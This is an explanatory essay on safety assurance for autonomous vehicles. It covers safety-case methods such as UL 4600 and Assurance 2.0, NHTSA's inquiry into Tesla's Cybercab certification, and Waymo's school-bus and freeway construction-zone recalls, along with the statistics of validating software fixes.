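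Someone still has to write the specification. Omohundro's example is a DNA synthesis machine that accepts only sequences from an approved list, which a biosafety board might draw up. A board can approve DNA sequences one by one, but nobody can do that for every scene on a city street.

Another commenter defended a more modest benefit. If every component and connection has a proof, any remaining error must come from a mismatch between the world and either the model or the specification. This would help the van's assessors, who could stop looking for coding mistakes and spend their time on questions like what might be on the road. Ammann, too, argues only that the approach deserves serious investment, and does not present it as a complete solution.

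### Searching for omissions

Other methods try to make the writers of a safety case look for what they have missed. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, provides long lists of prompts. Engineers must address the topics that apply and explain why the others don't. Because people outside the project wrote the prompts, they can cover something the team forgot. A prompt about road surfaces might make an engineer think of diesel on the road, but it might just as easily lead to another test on wet asphalt.

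UL 4600 also encourages teams to start with the argument. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) reports that car makers often leave the safety case until the end of development. A team that gathers its evidence first tends to build the argument around whatever it has, a bias that has contributed to serious incidents in aviation. The van's engineers began with 2,000 successful braking tests and asked what those tests could support. If they had begun with the claim "the van can tell when grip is poor", they would have had to work out what evidence it needed.

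The standard's other main tool is monitoring in service, using measurements that show whether a claim in the safety case still holds. Counting recorded domain exits would miss the diesel, but counting the times the van slowed less than its grip estimate predicted could catch it, because that measures the assumption itself rather than the listed causes.

Suppose each of 100 vans brakes 60 times an hour, and a tenth of the unlisted conditions involve poor grip. The fleet then brakes on an unexpectedly slippery surface about five times a week. Most of these stops are harmless, but if they are firm enough to make the wheels slip, the engineers learn of the problem within days. Waiting for a death caused by poor grip would take 23 years on average, at the rates assumed earlier. The engineers can learn of the problem early only if someone has recognised grip as an assumption worth measuring.

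The University of York's guidance, known as SACE, takes engineers through a series of activities that each fill in part of the safety argument. Engineers start with the operating context and later have to argue that the system stays safe when it leaves that context. For the van, they therefore have to explain how it detects that it has left. An assessor who asks what the grip estimate relies on has a good chance of noticing that it can't sense diesel, but the omission will remain if the assessor accepts "temperature, rain and wheel slip" as an answer.

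Assurance 2.0, developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, aims for a judgement that no credible new information would overturn. Engineers record in the safety case the reasons a claim might be false, called defeaters, and must either refute each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. A team might challenge the claim that the van can tell when grip is poor by writing "the road could be slippery on a warm, dry day". They could refute this only with evidence that such roads are rare enough or that the van copes with them.

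This aim is hard to meet on an open street, and a team that believes in its product may look for defeaters it can easily refute. In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), from the University of Warwick and Wayve, list confirmation bias and the difficulty of handling defeaters in practice among the method's weaknesses. They divide a vehicle's life into requirements, testing and service, and examine each phase under six headings borrowed from factory quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. The headings make it harder to forget a whole subject, but a team can still miss a detail within one, as happened when the van's domain table had a row for the road surface but did not cover the diesel.

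There is little published evidence that any of these methods helps engineers find omissions. Chen and colleagues apply their framework to an end-to-end driving system, and Loba and colleagues illustrate their process with a vehicle that reaches the edge of its domain. These examples show that engineers can use a method, but not that it helps them find more omissions. Sivakumar and colleagues note that researchers have sometimes tested reusable argument patterns only on simple systems, such as a simplified airbag controller. They add that researchers who propose methods for learned components often don't publish a complete safety case, so outsiders can't check it for gaps.

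A fairer test would not be hard to design. Researchers could delete 20 known hazards from a finished specification, give it to several teams that use different methods and one that uses none, and compare how many hazards each team recovers. The test would still only measure how well teams find hazards that somebody already knew about.

### The Cybercab's certificate

A certificate can leave out even more than a safety case. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles to federal standards that mostly concern equipment. On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, a driverless taxi with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla had certified that the vehicle met every applicable standard. The same day, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. Its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) lists what the agency wants to examine,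 including how far the certificate depended on treating some standards as inapplicable.

The certificate's coverage depends largely on which standards count as "applicable." The brake standard, for example, requires that a foot control activate the brakes, as Rivers (2026) notes in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*. Its writers assumed a human driver. Tesla could argue that the rule has no purpose in a car without a driver, and that is reasonable for the pedal itself. But each standard that Tesla sets aside reduces how much of the car the certificate covers.

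*NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026) reports that on 10 September NHTSA ordered Tesla to answer 21 requests under oath, with penalties of up to $139 million for failing to answer fully and truthfully. In one request, the agency asked which standards Tesla believes don't apply. Rivers reports that it also asked whether Tesla had fitted temporary controls to certify the car. If so, some of the evidence would come from a car that differs from the one carrying passengers.

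Even a correct certificate would not show how well the car drives. The brake standard tests how well a car stops once its brakes are on, but not whether software applies them when a child steps into the road. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that many of the standards are decades old and assume a human driver. The agency began work on performance requirements for automated driving only in March 2026. It is also revising the existing rules, and in June it proposed changes to the brake standard for vehicles without manual controls. If the agency drops the foot-control rule, the Cybercab could come closer to compliance without driving any differently. For the same reason, if Tesla has broken the current rule, that is not evidence that the car drives badly.

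NHTSA examines driving behaviour after crashes. Companies reported 517 crashes involving automated driving systems between June and the end of 2025. From June 2025 to July 2026, the agency followed up on these crashes and on reports about driver-assistance systems. This work contributed to seven investigations and seven recalls. Such follow-up can reveal a dangerous pattern, but only after the vehicles are on the road.

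Amazon's Zoox took a route that gives the regulator more control. It certified its own robotaxi, which has no manual controls, in 2022, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026). After about two years of dispute with NHTSA, it agreed to seek an exemption. The exemption, granted in the summer of 2026, limits Zoox to 2,500 vehicles a year. NHTSA (2026) had invited public comment in March on the petition, which covered parts of eight standards, including those on windscreen wipers and defrosting.

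Exemptions also let NHTSA set conditions on how and where the vehicles operate, and change those conditions as the software develops. The conditions can address driving, which the equipment standards don't. Tesla maintains that the Cybercab needs no exemption. If Tesla is right, it avoids the limit on the number of vehicles, the public comments and the operating conditions. In its statement on the inquiry, the agency insists that existing standards remain in force until it finishes rewriting them.

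Tesla answered the order after NHTSA extended the deadline to 30 October. The public version of its reply is one sentence declaring the entire file confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether Tesla set the foot-control rule aside or found a way to meet it.

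## Revising the specification after deployment

Once the van is delivering parcels, its engineers can compare the safety case with what happens on the road. Some claims in the safety case will turn out to be false, and the engineers will then have to revise the specification while the fleet is operating.

### From a surprise to a repair

Someone must first notice that something unexpected has happened. Engineers then work out whether the specification or its implementation failed, correct whichever did, test the change for side effects, and check in service that it worked.

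The formula W, S ⊢ R helps with the diagnosis because it leaves only three places for the fault.

| What the records show | Where the fault is | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The van broke its specification | The implementation | The software or hardware |
| The van met its specification, but an assumption was false | W | The assumption, and every rule in S that relied on it |
| The van met its specification and the assumptions were true | The step from W and S to R | S, or R if no specification could achieve it |

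An injury to a customer at one of the van's lockers could belong in any of these rows. The van must treat a person beside it as present until it has detected them leaving. If the software stopped treating a kneeling customer as present after two seconds, it broke that rule. If the customer knelt where no camera could see, the software worked correctly, but an assumption about what the cameras could see was false. If the customer stood 1.2 metres away with a coat caught in a closed locker door, the van followed its one-metre rule correctly, but the rule was inadequate, and retraining the detector would not fix it.

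Repairs can also create new conflicts between requirements. A specification with 400 requirements contains 79,800 pairs, and a change in how the software predicts people's movements could bring any pair into conflict for the first time. Engineers therefore repeat their old tests after every change and add a test for each past incident, but these tests still miss any conflict that nobody has thought of.

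### Two indicators for the van

UL 4600 recommends in-service measurements called safety performance indicators. Each one tests a single claim in the safety case and has a threshold at which the claim fails. The crash rate per million kilometres is a poor substitute because it reveals a problem only after a crash and doesn't identify which claim failed.

| Claim in the safety case | Indicator | Claim fails at |
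|---|---|---|
| The detector reports all but 1 in 100,000 people in the path before they are 35 metres away | People it first reports closer than that, although the laser scanner had recorded them in plain view farther off | Four in 100 days |
| The van never pulls away with a person within one metre | Departures in which human reviewers, watching recordings, see somebody that close | One |

If 100 vans each brake for ten people a day, they brake for 100,000 people in 100 days. A detector that barely satisfies the first claim would report one of them late on average, and the chance of four or more late reports is about 2%. Engineers should investigate each late report, but a fourth in those 100 days is strong evidence that the claim is false.

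The reviewers have to pick departures at random, because the van can't flag the customers its detector missed. Suppose the fleet makes 6,000 departures a day, the reviewers watch 60 of them, and a van pulls away too early once in 1,000 departures. On average, the reviewers would find the first case after 17 days, by which time about 100 would have occurred. A pressure sensor in the step below the lockers would catch some cases sooner. Each indicator needs a source of information other than the component it checks, or it will miss the same cases the component misses.

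According to UN News, the UN rules of June 2026 legally require manufacturers to continuously monitor and report how their vehicles perform, so that authorities can assess them after deployment. Manufacturers must also have an audited safety management system for the vehicle's whole life and fit equipment that records safety-relevant data. How much an authority learns depends on which events the manufacturer reports. An authority that received only crash reports would have missed all the school bus violations described next.

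### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children while its red lights flash and its stop arm, a folding sign on its side, is extended. Every state applies this rule to both directions of traffic on two-lane roads without a median, but state laws differ for wider roads (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*).

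On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car approached a stopped school bus from a side street in Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus near children who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. The agency opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles (3.2 million km) a week at the time, so NHTSA considered it likely that similar incidents had already happened.

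NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of the cause. The cars had a rule against holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After the update, some cars stopped for a school bus, calculated that they were blocking it, and drove on while its stop arm was still out.

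Engineers identified the fault in October while examining a rise in such incidents, and Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December it filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix. The company knew of 12 related citations, the last on 14 November, but no collisions.

Austin's school district could count violations unusually well because it had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News. By late November it had documented 19 violations by Waymo vehicles and asked Waymo to stop operating when children were travelling to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it would comply. Waymo refused. When it announced the recall, it said its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*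 (2025).

But the violations continued, and on 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the recall's remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had fully deployed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

This shows that the fix didn't end the violations, but it may have reduced them. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and almost a year has passed since then. In Austin, the weekly rate fell by more than half, even allowing for school holidays. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* dates the start of the district's count to the first week of classes in August, so the 19 violations occurred over about 14 weeks. The Texas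 Tribune (2026) reports that the district had issued 25 tickets by early March, which suggests about six more violations in the next 15 weeks.

Nobody outside NHTSA and Waymo can reconcile Austin's figures with the agency's. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA's filing keeps the total number of incidents confidential. A fair comparison would also need the number of times Waymo's cars encountered a stopped school bus before and after the fix. NHTSA asked for encounter figures in December 2025, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1*.

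### More than one cause

Waymo's explanation doesn't seem to cover every incident. Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, objects that many of the videos show cars that never visibly slowed. A rule about getting out of the bus's way explains why a car sets off again, but not why it fails to slow. The dates also raise doubt, because Atlanta's count of nine violations begins in May 2025, according to Blad, three months before the release that Waymo blames. In December, Waymo also collected data on Austin's buses, including their light patterns, which suggests that recognising the signals was part of the problem.

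Remote staff caused at least one violation. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a Waymo car with nobody aboard correctly stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car then sent a query to a remote assistance agent in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the bus illegally, four of them before the Waymo moved.

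Reordering two rules in the software couldn't have prevented that mistake. A better specification would account for the unequal consequences of errors. A wrong "yes" delays the van for perhaps half a minute, but a wrong "no" can send it towards a child. The specification could therefore require two people to agree before the van passes a bus. If each is wrong once in 200 times and their mistakes are independent, both are wrong once in 40,000 times. An unclear picture could mislead both, so the van should also stay put whenever its own sensors detect an extended stop arm.

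NHTSA's inquiry covers more than the fault in the recall. The recall describes cars that stop or begin to stop for a school bus and then proceed too soon, but NHTSA's information request also includes cars that pass a bus as its stop arm starts to extend. Waymo could therefore have fixed the fault it described and still have other violations that NHTSA counts.

The law was clear, so the requirement R was not at fault. The rule about priority vehicles was a specification fault because it outranked the rule about staying stopped, though this did little harm until new prediction software brought the two into conflict. The remote agent's mistake exposed a second weakness, since the car was allowed to act on one unchecked answer. But if a car never slowed for a clearly visible bus, it most likely broke a correct specification. According to Waymo's report, the fix passed validation before release,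 so the tests evidently missed some of the ways a car could fail.

A crash in Santa Monica, California, later that January raised a more typical specification question. A Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school, causing minor injuries. The company reported that its car had braked from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph (10 km/h), and that in its model an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph (23 km/h). That comparison uses the same initial speed for both drivers, but a careful driver might have passed a school more slowly at arrival time. NHTSA is examining how the cars are intended to behave in those conditions.

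### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo filed another recall in June 2026, covering 3,871 vehicles that could enter closed freeway construction zones and continue at speed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs on 11 and 19 April. The closures had been planned in advance, so they were foreseeable, as was the crater that led to the Hakuto-R lander's crash. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had given its cars better information about closures and changed how they responded.

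On 18 May, seven more cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo found that its software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. April's measures probably weren't enough because better information about planned closures may not help a car that gives another hazard priority. As with the school buses, a reasonable rule about one danger had overridden the rule that should have kept the car out of another.

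The company restricted freeway driving again the next day. It began installing new software on 16 June and started returning its cars to freeways on 25 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones and ranked them higher among the hazards. It also made a car slow down when it detected a possible construction zone. This last change is the most useful if recognition fails again, because it reduces the danger before the software has confirmed the construction zone.

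Waymo took a similar approach to flooding that spring. According to NHTSA (2026), it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while still developing a software remedy for cars that could drive into standing water. In both cases the company narrowed the operational design domain before repairing the software, which it had refused to do around school buses.

### How many encounters a fix needs

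A week without complaints is not enough evidence that a fix works. Suppose engineers want 95% confidence that a car fails at fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters with a stopped school bus. By the rule of three, they need about 3,000 encounters without a failure. If the car fails at one of them, they need about 4,700.

Even a good fix can easily fail this test.

| True failure rate after the fix | Chance of 3,000 encounters without a failure |
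|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 55% |
| 1 in 30,000 | 90% |

A fix five times better than the target has a 45% chance of failing at least once in testing. Engineers who respond by changing the software again may replace a good fix with a worse one, and they must restart the test count from zero. But a company that tries three inadequate fixes, each with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, has a 14% chance that at least one passes by luck.

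The encounters also have to resemble the ones that caused trouble. If only 2% of 3,000 encounters happen at dusk, that leaves 60. If the system doesn't fail in any of those, engineers can conclude only that its failure rate at dusk is probably below 5%.

Waymo's chief safety officer said in January 2026 that its cars handled thousands of school bus encounters a week, so the fleet could collect 3,000 within days. But at 3,000 encounters a week, a violation rate of 1 in 1,000 means three violations a week. To show that the fleet commits fewer than one violation per 36-week school year, Waymo would need about 324,000 encounters without a violation, which would take three school years.

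Waymo says it has received no citations since March. A rough calculation suggests that this is some evidence of improvement. Koopman put the number of Waymo's cars in Austin at about 200, or 6.5% of the recalled fleet. If they had 6.5% of 3,000 weekly encounters, they met about 200 stopped buses a week, or 4,000 over the roughly 20 weeks of school between March and the start of the query. Every school bus in Austin has a camera. If the cameras caught every violation, the failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,300. The estimate depends on Waymo's own statement and on the guess that "thousands" means 3,000. It also doesn't identify which change made the difference, and NHTSA would need to know that before it could call the original remedy adequate.

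### Who bears the risk of discovery

Developers have a strong reason to keep learning after deployment, because many rare conditions will not appear in any affordable amount of testing. A test team might never have thought of a case where the car stops for a bus and a remote worker then gives it the wrong answer about that bus. Deployment also has benefits while developers are still learning. In response to the Austin violations, Waymo pointed to its low rate of crashes that injure pedestrians. Developers can also install one repair in every vehicle in a fleet, whereas each human driver has to learn separately.

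The objection to revising the specification after deployment is that the public bears the risk while the company learns. Passengers choose to ride in a driverless taxi, but a child crossing in front of a school bus hasn't agreed to help test the taxi. In a letter quoted by the AI Incident Database, a lawyer for Austin's school district objected to Waymo endangering students "while it attempts to implement a fix". Koopman again argues that a good average record doesn't excuse avoidable violations.

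Waymo's defenders can reply that people break the law against passing stopped school buses an estimated 42 million times a year. Koopman answers that, in Austin's records, about 98% of drivers ticketed in the first semester did not receive a second ticket. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he also compares 24 violations by about 200 Waymo cars with a rate of roughly 1% among the area's human drivers, and suggests that Waymo did perhaps ten times worse. That comparison is too harsh, because a taxi that works all day passes many more buses than a family car. His point about repeat offences is stronger, because all the Waymo cars run much the same software, so in effect the same driver kept offending after the first ticket.

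The two sides disagree less about whether to restrict exposure than about when. Waymo gave up freeway driving within a day of the May incidents, but would not suspend service at school times, which was all Austin's school district asked for and would have stopped its taxis twice a day. Koopman would accept an even smaller restriction, as long as Waymo kept its cars away from buses that were loading or unloading until it had shown that the problem was solved. Waymo could avoid scheduled stops, treat every stopped school bus as active, or put safety drivers in the cars. He asks only that a robotaxi do at least as well in each situation as a careful and competent driver.

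Koopman has the better case. The need to discover unknown faults can justify the first incident, but not repeated exposure to a fault the company knows about and has a practical way to avoid. The case for staying in service would be stronger if nobody could isolate the danger from the rest of the driving, as with an unlisted object that might appear on any street. But school buses run on published schedules, and Austin's district has had an app for tracking them since 2016.

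Engineers can still collect evidence while a restriction is in place. The van's engineers could make it wait at every stopped school bus until the bus drives away, while the new software records when it would have set off. If each wait adds 20 seconds, 3,000 encounters add up to about 17 hours of delay across the fleet, and a mistake in the software appears in the records without the van acting on it. This method works only when the van recognises the bus. To test whether it does, the engineers would need safety drivers in the vans, or the buses' positions from the school district.
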